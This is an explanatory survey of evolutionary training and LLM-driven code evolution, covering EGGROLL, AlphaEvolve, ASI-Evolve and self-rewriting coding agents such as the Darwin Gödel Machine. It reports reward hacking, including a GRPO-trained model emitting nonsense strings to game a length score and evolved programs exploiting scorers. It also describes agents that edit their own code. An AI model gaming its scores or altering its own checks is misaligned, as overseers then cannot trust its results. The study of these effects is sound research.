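Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 mutated copies per step. The model did all its arithmetic in small whole numbers, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer with the same number of layers, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better), but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was also a weak baseline, because its training used plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive variants that transformers usually need.

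The results were better when the model had already learned from text. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On a third set of competition problems, it improved only from 11% to 13%. Kaya and Hashemi later made the method more efficient by testing each mutation once and comparing the score with the average of the other copies. EGGROLL's published code tests each mutation twice, once added and once subtracted. In the same training time, the change raised another 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44.7% to 52.8%.

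### Side effects: reward hacking, consistency and forgetting

*Objective hacking*, usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning, is raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by training a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers. The fitness function compared the length of each answer with the length of the shortest correct one, and ignored whether the answer was right. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a sufficiently strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Evolution reached similar scores without any penalty, and the researchers saw no nonsense in its answers.

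Their explanation is that evolution strategies improve the average score of a whole neighbourhood of networks. A trick that works only with very precise weights would fail in most of the mutated copies, so it would not raise that average much. This is plausible, but averaging offers no protection against tricks that survive small changes to the weights. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one task and one model. *Back to Basics* (2018) tested evolution strategies on Atari games and found that they learned to exploit the environment in some games.

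Evolution's scores also varied less between runs. Over four runs of the short-answer task, the standard deviation of the score was 0.004 to 0.008 for evolution and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. But evolution's effects on other tasks may vary more. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn and measured how much each round of training changed its answers on the other three tasks, relative to the change on the task it was learning. This ratio averaged 0.53 for evolution and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations over three runs of 0.41 and 0.11, respectively.

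Forgetting is a more serious weakness. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With evolution, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues got a more mixed result. Across their four tasks, evolution lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, evolution gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

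The likely cause is the irrelevant movement. If it is a random walk, then after $T$ steps with $N$ copies the weights should have moved a distance of about

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

Hoy and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and 100 steps per task on a model with about 4 billion weights. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far and left 88% of them practically unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution. Nearly all of the change that evolution makes to a model therefore has nothing to do with the task, which makes it harder to find out what the model learned by comparing its weights before and after. According to the formula, using fewer steps or more copies would reduce this unrelated change. Stopping after 100 steps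 instead of 300 avoided the sharpest losses on earlier tasks, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the new ones.

### Evolved architectures and learning rules

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved architectures from a population of 1,000 very simple networks. The algorithm repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and replaced it with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a layer, connect two distant layers or change the learning rate. Gradient descent trained each new network before the algorithm measured its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the search reached 94.6% accuracy, a little below the best human designs of the time.

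Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to beat hand-designed networks. People fixed the overall layout of the network, and evolution designed two small modules that the layout repeats many times. At each step, the algorithm drew 25 networks from a population of 100, added a mutated copy of the best one, and deleted the oldest network in the population instead of the worst. A mediocre design can get a high score from one lucky training run, but because every network is eventually deleted, a design can persist only if its descendants train well too. The search covered about 20,000 networks and took 450 GPUs about a week. A larger version of the winner set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark.

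Both searches trained their candidates with gradient descent. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) instead evolved the learning rule itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction, and updated the memory once given the right answer. The available instructions were simple mathematical operations, such as adding vectors or multiplying matrices, and did not include taking a derivative. The search started from empty programs, and mutations inserted, deleted or altered instructions at random.

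Nearly all such programs are useless, so the search relied on fast testing, at 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. On artificial tasks, evolution rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. On simplified image tasks, it added several techniques that researchers had invented by hand, such as averaging the weights during training. When the search started from an existing algorithm, evolution adapted it to the task. With little training data, it produced something like dropout, which adds random noise to prevent a network from memorising examples. When the task required fast learning, it made the step size shrink over time.

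This is probably the most impressive result of purely random mutation in machine learning, because people supplied so little of the answer. But everything it rediscovered was already in common use, and the search worked only because testing a candidate took a fraction of a millisecond. A search that had to train a language model for every candidate could test far fewer.

### Evolved model merging

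Evolutionary algorithms can also combine existing models. If two models started as copies of the same network and were then trained differently, averaging their weights sometimes produces a model with the skills of both. The right proportions differ from layer to layer, and people used to choose them by intuition and trial and error. *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to find these proportions.

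An evolutionary search merged a Japanese language model with two English models for mathematics. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. The merging used no gradient training. The search was also easier because it only had to find a set of mixing proportions instead of billions of weights.

### Where random mutation competes with gradients

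Evolution strategies compete best with gradient-based training when the gradients are poor. In reinforcement learning on language models, a single score for a long answer has to guide all the changes to the weights, so the gradient is a noisy estimate too, and evolution loses less by ignoring it. Rough parity with GRPO is therefore believable, although these comparisons only cover models with up to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest current models. In pretraining, every word of text provides a useful gradient, and the 180-fold difference in GPU-hours makes evolution uncompetitive.

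Evolution can also be the better choice when memory is limited, because it only has to run the model, while gradient methods also have to store intermediate results and statistics for the weights. Sarkar and colleagues could not use GRPO on their 14-billion-weight model for this reason. Other objectives don't fit ordinary gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its reward depends on how a model's answer relates to a separate answer about the model's own knowledge.

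In most of these successes, the search was already easier because pretraining had produced a model that tolerates random changes, people had fixed most of the architecture, or there were only a few mixing proportions to search. *Hyper-ES* deliberately makes the search easier by using gradient-like directions to define a small space and running evolution only within it. The search for long programs is harder to simplify in this way because a random edit usually breaks them, and systems that evolve such programs now mostly use a language model to write the mutations.

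## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

A language model trained on code can propose edits that often run and have a sensible purpose, which random mutations of code almost never do. This makes it practical to evolve long programs, including those that train AI systems. Since 2025, such searches have slightly reduced the cost of training Gemini, Google's family of language models, and have improved several parts of the training process in academic experiments. It is less clear how much evolution contributed to these gains, because a language model that makes many independent attempts often does nearly as well.

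### Why random edits break programs

If a Python function's only line is `return price * quantity`, swapping one of the line's 23 characters for another printable character gives 2,162 possible mutants. About 1% of these run, and nearly all of those return the wrong number, for instance because they add the quantity instead of multiplying by it. The mutants that don't run contain a misspelled name or break Python's grammar. Useful changes are rarer still, because many need several edits at once, such as one line that defines a new setting and another that uses it.

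Earlier systems reduced the problem by allowing only certain kinds of edit. AutoML-Zero, the search that rediscovered gradient descent, inserted and altered whole instructions from a handwritten list. But Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular domain. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same obstacle in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, where they discuss older self-improving systems that had to search huge spaces of low-level code or raw network weights. Foundation models shrink the search to changes that have a reasonable chance of working.

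*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of this idea. Training data for code models includes records of how programmers changed their programs, so a model can imitate the edits a person would probably make. The researchers used such a model to mutate Python programs that build simulated walking robots, and combined it with a quality diversity algorithm, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain the model had never seen in training. This gave the researchers training data that hadn't existed before, which they used to train a new model to design a robot for a given terrain.

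Imitating programmers probably has a drawback too. A model that proposes edits a human would be likely to make will rarely propose something no programmer would think of, and finding such things was one of the original attractions of evolutionary algorithms.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Language models also make plausible mistakes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which deals with these mistakes by running every program the model writes and scoring the result. A false idea uses some computation but doesn't survive. The Google DeepMind team used this method to beat the best known results on several mathematical problems.

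AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same principle to much larger programs. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips in parallel |
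| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Large, with better results from better models |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, their results and background material |

AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks of code that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidates.
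2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, adding instructions and any equations or papers that the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit by quoting a passage of the parent's code and writing a replacement for it. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
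4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It usually starts with small tests, so that faulty programs fail cheaply, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database is the archive. It preserves variety by keeping good programs of different kinds and by dividing the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The user's evaluator is the fitness function.

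In the white paper's illustration of a mutation, the parent program trains an image classifier to 86.2% accuracy. The language model proposes a larger network and a training method that discourages very large weights, writes a few sentences on why both should help, and makes the two edits to the code. A random search would have been extremely unlikely to make either change.

Successive mutations can also add up. In the best-known example, AlphaEvolve started with a simple program that searches for ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 mutations, it improved the program's training method, starting values and loss function. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the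 time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

### What has AlphaEvolve done for AI development?

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips that train and run its AI models. The table shows the results that Novikov and colleagues report, and how Google made sure the evolved code was correct.

| Target | Result | Protection against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (a low-level program for AI chips) that multiplies matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divides up the matrices, not the mathematics |
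| Formula that ranks machines for each job in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | The formula ranks only machines that are already able to run the job |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in transformers | 32% faster for one important model | Tests on random inputs, then a check by experts |

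The matrix kernel is the clearest case of an AI system speeding up its own development, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. Optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering work, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The researchers tuned the kernel on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers use and tested it on the other half, so the 23% speedup does not come from overfitting to particular shapes.

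But a 1% saving is small, and the same kernel can't yield much more. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this reduces total training time by 1%, the kernel's original share of training time was about

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5\%$$

so even an infinitely fast version would save only 5%. For comparison, at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, the computation used in the largest training runs grows by 1% in a little over two days. Novikov and colleagues themselves call the gains moderate and say that the feedback loop takes months. The chip result is weaker still, since other design software independently found the same simplification later in the process.

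A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the tool was in regular use and was helping to design each new generation of TPUs. Chief scientist Jeff Dean says that one circuit it proposed was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the chip. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That gain far exceeds Google's 1%, probably because Klarna's code had been optimised much less beforehand. The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it shows that AlphaEvolve is more widely used but not that its improvements to Gemini are compounding.

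Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and released it generally on July 9, 2026. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), a customer needs only a starting program and an evaluator. Google's service proposes the mutations, and the customer's computers run and score them. Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and its engineers say it found rewrites that no engineer would have tried. Google chose which customer stories to publish, so they give little evidence of how often the method fails. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

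### ASI-Evolve: evolving architectures, data and learning algorithms

Speeding up a kernel shortens training but doesn't change the resulting model. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve parts of the process that determine how good the model is. To the usual loop, they added a collection of notes from human research, from which the system retrieves relevant items for each prompt. They also added a language model that reads the full logs of each experiment and writes a short report on what worked, for use in later prompts.

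| What evolved | Measure | Human baseline | Best evolved version | Another human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Average benchmark score | 51.04 (DeltaNet) | 52.01 | 51.38 (Mamba2) |
| Training data | Average benchmark score | 40.17 (Nemotron-CC, uncleaned) | 44.13 | 42.42 (DCLM) |
| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | AIME 2024 accuracy | 20.0% (GRPO) | 31.7% | Not compared |

In the architecture search, the goal was to improve on DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while DeltaNet's grows in proportion to the length. ASI-Evolve produced 1,350 candidates. It first trained tiny networks of about 20 million weights, then larger versions of the promising ones, and 105 of these beat DeltaNet. The researchers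 trained five of them at 1.3 billion weights. The best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, almost three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a well-known human design.

That comparison makes the evolved design look somewhat better than it is, because searches of this kind partly overfit to the benchmarks that guide them. The winner gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search but only 0.25 on six others. Xu and colleagues also warn that the new architectures may run slower on real hardware than the best human-engineered ones, because the system designs the mechanism but doesn't write optimised code for the chip.

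The data search evolved instructions for cleaning academic text. Models trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher than models trained on the original, but only 1.71 higher than models trained on DCLM, the strongest human-made dataset in the comparison. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 27.5% to 46.1%, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 65.3% to 62.2%.

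In the third search, ten algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and three of them clearly beat it in every domain tested on a model with 14 billion. The AIME gain amounts to only three or four more correct answers, because the 2024 competition had 30 problems. The system had also read ten later papers that improved on GRPO. The published comparison includes only GRPO itself, so it doesn't show whether the evolved algorithms beat those human refinements.

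Human research contributed a lot throughout. The researchers classified 51.7% of all the architectures as derived from the notes on human papers and 10.1% as novel. Of the 105 successful ones, they classified only 6.6% as novel. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes lead author Xu Weixian as saying that the team does not pursue "blind evolution" and that people always supply the initial purpose and the core ideas.

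### Does evolution do the work, or does the language model?

In an evolutionary search with a language model, progress comes from both the model's extensive programming knowledge and selection, which builds on whatever has worked so far. The natural control experiment removes selection by sampling many independent programs from the same model and keeping the best.

Novikov and colleagues ran a version of this test in which the model received the same starting program every time. This setup did clearly worse than the full system on both problems they tried. Later comparisons using other evolutionary systems have been much less favourable to evolution.

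*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the open-source system ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. The first was independent sampling. In the second, the model wrote a batch of programs, then saw a random few of those that had run without crashing, regardless of their scores, and wrote another batch. Each method had $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably at a much lower cost.

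One important exception is the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues could not rerun AlphaEvolve because it is closed-source, so its advantage could come from a better search, a bigger budget or more expert advice in the prompt.

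Expert advice can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem includes hints about where to place the circles. It found the best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. How people formulate the problem can matter even more. On one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

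Budgets are also hard to compare. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured them in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. A mutation prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. On average, independent sampling could make almost six attempts with the tokens used for one mutation. When the researchers compared the approaches at equal token budgets and removed programs that exploited the scoring, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task, including one in which sampling was slightly ahead.

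The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution did 23% to 28% better on it. Oved and colleagues attribute this to how long a good program for this problem can keep being improved through edits. On the other tasks, the model could write an almost equally good program from scratch.

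Evolution's average advantage on these tasks was small whether measured by tokens (7%) or by proposals (9%), so the choice of unit matters less than the paper's title suggests. Counting proposals is more relevant to AI research, where training a candidate can take far more compute than writing it, and the number of candidates is a better measure of the compute used than the number of tokens.

A single run is also a poor guide to how good a method is. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on several tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers, the method that looked worst after a single run was the best when each method was judged by its best result from 40 runs. Most papers run each method one to three times, so many published rankings may be wrong.

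Evolutionary searches also waste much of their work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined the programs they produce and found that about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. On mathematics problems, adjusting the numerical settings of a single program from the middle of a run often matched the run's final results. Early mutations contribute new structure, but many later ones do what a standard tuning program could do using less computation.

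Defenders of evolution can point out that small budgets favour sampling. The token comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, so it used only about a fifth of the recorded evolutionary search. At that budget, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for managing mobile networks, found the same pattern with 64 proposals per run.

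Some experiments also support particular parts of the method. *CUCo* (2026), which optimises communication between GPUs, got 17% better performance from a population than from repeatedly refining one program. *ParEVO* (2026), which writes parallel code, reliably got stuck when the researchers switched off the archive that keeps different kinds of program. But these experiments compare the method with weaker forms of iterative search, so they don't show that evolution would beat independent sampling at equal cost.

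On this evidence, the language model accounts for most of the progress on tasks where it can write a good program in one attempt. Selection matters more when the best programs need many successive improvements, as in the Heilbronn problem and perhaps the 15-mutation matrix search. Nobody has run a comparably careful test on the design of large AI models, where the result would matter most. If the language model accounts for most of the progress there too, better models will speed up AI research with or without an evolutionary algorithm.

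### A search is only as good as its automatic score

All of these methods, including independent sampling, need a score that a computer can calculate without human help. Novikov and colleagues name this requirement as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it excludes most problems that require physical experiments. The requirement also explains why the clearest successes in AI development are improvements in speed. A computer can time a kernel in seconds and check its output against the original. Scoring whether a model reasons well or is safe to deploy takes much longer and is much less reliable.

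Defining the score can be difficult even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They discovered many of the requirements only after seeing the first results.

When the right score takes too much computation to measure, researchers use a substitute. ASI-Evolve judged architectures partly by training tiny networks and partly by asking a language model to rate how innovative the designs were. For data cleaning, a language model rated 50 documents before and after each treatment, and the researchers trained a model on the cleaned text only after the search was over. Both substitutes helped find improvements, but a method that works in a tiny network may fail in a large one, and a language model's rating doesn't directly measure performance.

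A noisy score causes problems even if it measures the right thing. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design agent harnesses, the programs around a language model, for solving AIME problems. Each method tested its candidates three times on the 2024 problems and kept the best. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points on the 2025 problems, and every evolved harness did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

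Luck can explain about half of that drop. According to the paper, each question needs about 60 repetitions to bring the standard deviation of the accuracy down to 0.5 points. With three repetitions, it is therefore about

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{60/3} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The highest-scoring of 50 equally good candidates will on average score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. The 2025 problems were probably harder as well, since majority-vote accuracy also fell by about 5 points.

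More testing reduces this error. Gideoni and colleagues retested only the most promising fifth of the candidates, which they estimate takes half the resources of testing every candidate thoroughly. With this retesting, independent sampling produced a harness that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. But repeating a test only makes the score more precise. If the test rewards the wrong thing, a longer search is more likely to find a program that exploits it.

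## Can an AI system evolve its own code?

Unlike AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve, several coding agents built since 2025 rewrite their own programs and use the rewritten versions to make the next changes. Some more than doubled their scores on programming benchmarks this way. But they change only the harness around the language model, not the model itself. It is also unclear whether their improvements speed up later ones.

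### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search starts from a single coding agent with two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays or replaces files, but only whole files. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept this agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see. Each iteration has five steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
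2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, such as a more precise way to edit files, and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent receives the request like any other programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt another 140.
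5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the search discards it.

The agent cannot change the selection rule, the archive or the tests, and it did not diagnose its own failures in these experiments. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the proposals because the researchers found it reasoned better than the other models available. Its prompt included the hidden tests for the failed task, so a proposal could have introduced answers to particular tasks into the agent's code. The researchers checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

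The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a programming task.

### How the search picks a parent

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children so far. For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ children that can still edit code, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

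The probability of picking an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with perfect scores don't take part. The first factor in the weight rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second factor shrinks with every working child the agent has, which prevents the search from using all its iterations on one agent.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30% and has none. Their weights are

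$$w_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0}} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.100, \qquad w_B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \times 1 \approx 0.119$$

Between these two, the search picks the weaker agent B with probability $0.119 / 0.219 \approx 54\%$. Before A had any children, its weight was 0.5, and the search would have picked it 81% of the time. Every working agent keeps a nonzero probability, so any of them can still become a parent late in the run.

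### What the 2025 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, producing one new agent per iteration. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent has to edit the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has shorter tasks in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes to the agents' own code and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The researchers also ran versions of the search with one component removed or changed.

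| Version of the search | Best agent on SWE-bench | Best agent on Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

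On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The 38.0% score on 50 tasks therefore overstated the agent's performance, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small test. These 2025 results used models mostly from 2024, and later agents score much higher.

The changes were sensible but not surprising, since human-designed agents already worked in similar ways. The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source ones. On Polyglot, the evolved agent easily beat Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing against that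 benchmark for a year.

The run in which the starting agent wrote every edit tests whether self-improvement matters. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, while the full system gained 30 and 24. So ordinary search over harnesses can account for about 60% of the improvement, and self-editing may account for the rest. Self-editing also seems to have made the edits more reliable, since 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote the edits.

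But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. All versions made the same number of edits, but the full system used far more computation. Extra computation might not have helped the weaker versions much, since the gains without self-improvement tapered off early. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

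The archive made a larger difference than self-editing. Without the archive, a bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent also did worse than the full system. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Sakana AI developed the system with a university laboratory, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes some low-scoring ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs. Robots in the maze experiments likewise had to pass through places with low fitness to reach the goal.

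### Do the improvements carry over to other models and tasks?

An evolved harness might suit only the quirks of one model or benchmark. To test this, the researchers ran the best agents with a different underlying model or on a different benchmark, without evolving them further.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
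| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred very well. It did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there, and it gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with its original model. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It gained little more than one point with each of the two Claude models, which suggests that much of what evolved on Polyglot made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues still take all of these results as evidence of general improvement. In their favor, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on all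 of them.

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, so most of the money went into scoring the agents. The machine's successors are therefore designed to make better use of each test.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects high-scoring agents as parents more often, on the assumption that they will produce better descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. Many high-scoring agents had weak descendants, and the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

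Their alternative pools the tests of an agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{estimated potential} = \frac{\text{tasks passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants}}$$

Say agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 and 36. A ranks higher on the agents' own scores, 50% against 40%, but B ranks higher when each agent's results are pooled with its children's, $93/180 \approx 52\%$ against $72/180 = 40\%$. In the experiments, the pooled estimate correlated with the descendants' best score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the most closely related tests when they calculated these figures, so that the estimate would not include the results it was being compared with.

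The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time. After each task, it can test a promising agent further or create a new one, so it doesn't have to finish a fixed set of tests on an agent that fails nine tasks in a row.

With GPT-5 writing the edits and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same start. The difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Part of this saving probably came from running tests and edits in parallel, without waiting for each other, rather than from choosing better parents.

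A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that people have checked for solvability. The agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the public leaderboard. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the evolved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent. For this model, automated search was roughly as good as people at designing harnesses.

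### Sharing discoveries between lineages

In both systems, an agent inherits only from its own ancestors. If one lineage has developed a good search tool and another has developed a good testing routine, no descendant will have both unless one lineage reinvents what the other has. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms can combine traits from two parents through recombination, but splicing together two long programs would usually break them. Two later systems instead let an agent read about the work of other lineages and adapt the ideas to its own code.

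*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parent agents at a time. Each parent receives the code changes, logs and test results of both, then edits its own code. The selection rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the tasks it solves differ from those solved by the agents most similar to it.

With the same number of agents and a similar cost of about $13,000 per SWE-bench run, the group method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Sharing seems to be the reason. The researchers identified nine especially useful kinds of tool that had appeared during evolution. The group method's best agent had eight of them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The Darwin Gödel Machine had discovered the other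 four too, but in other branches. When the researchers planted bugs in an agent's code, agents that could learn from a healthy partner repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, instead of 5.

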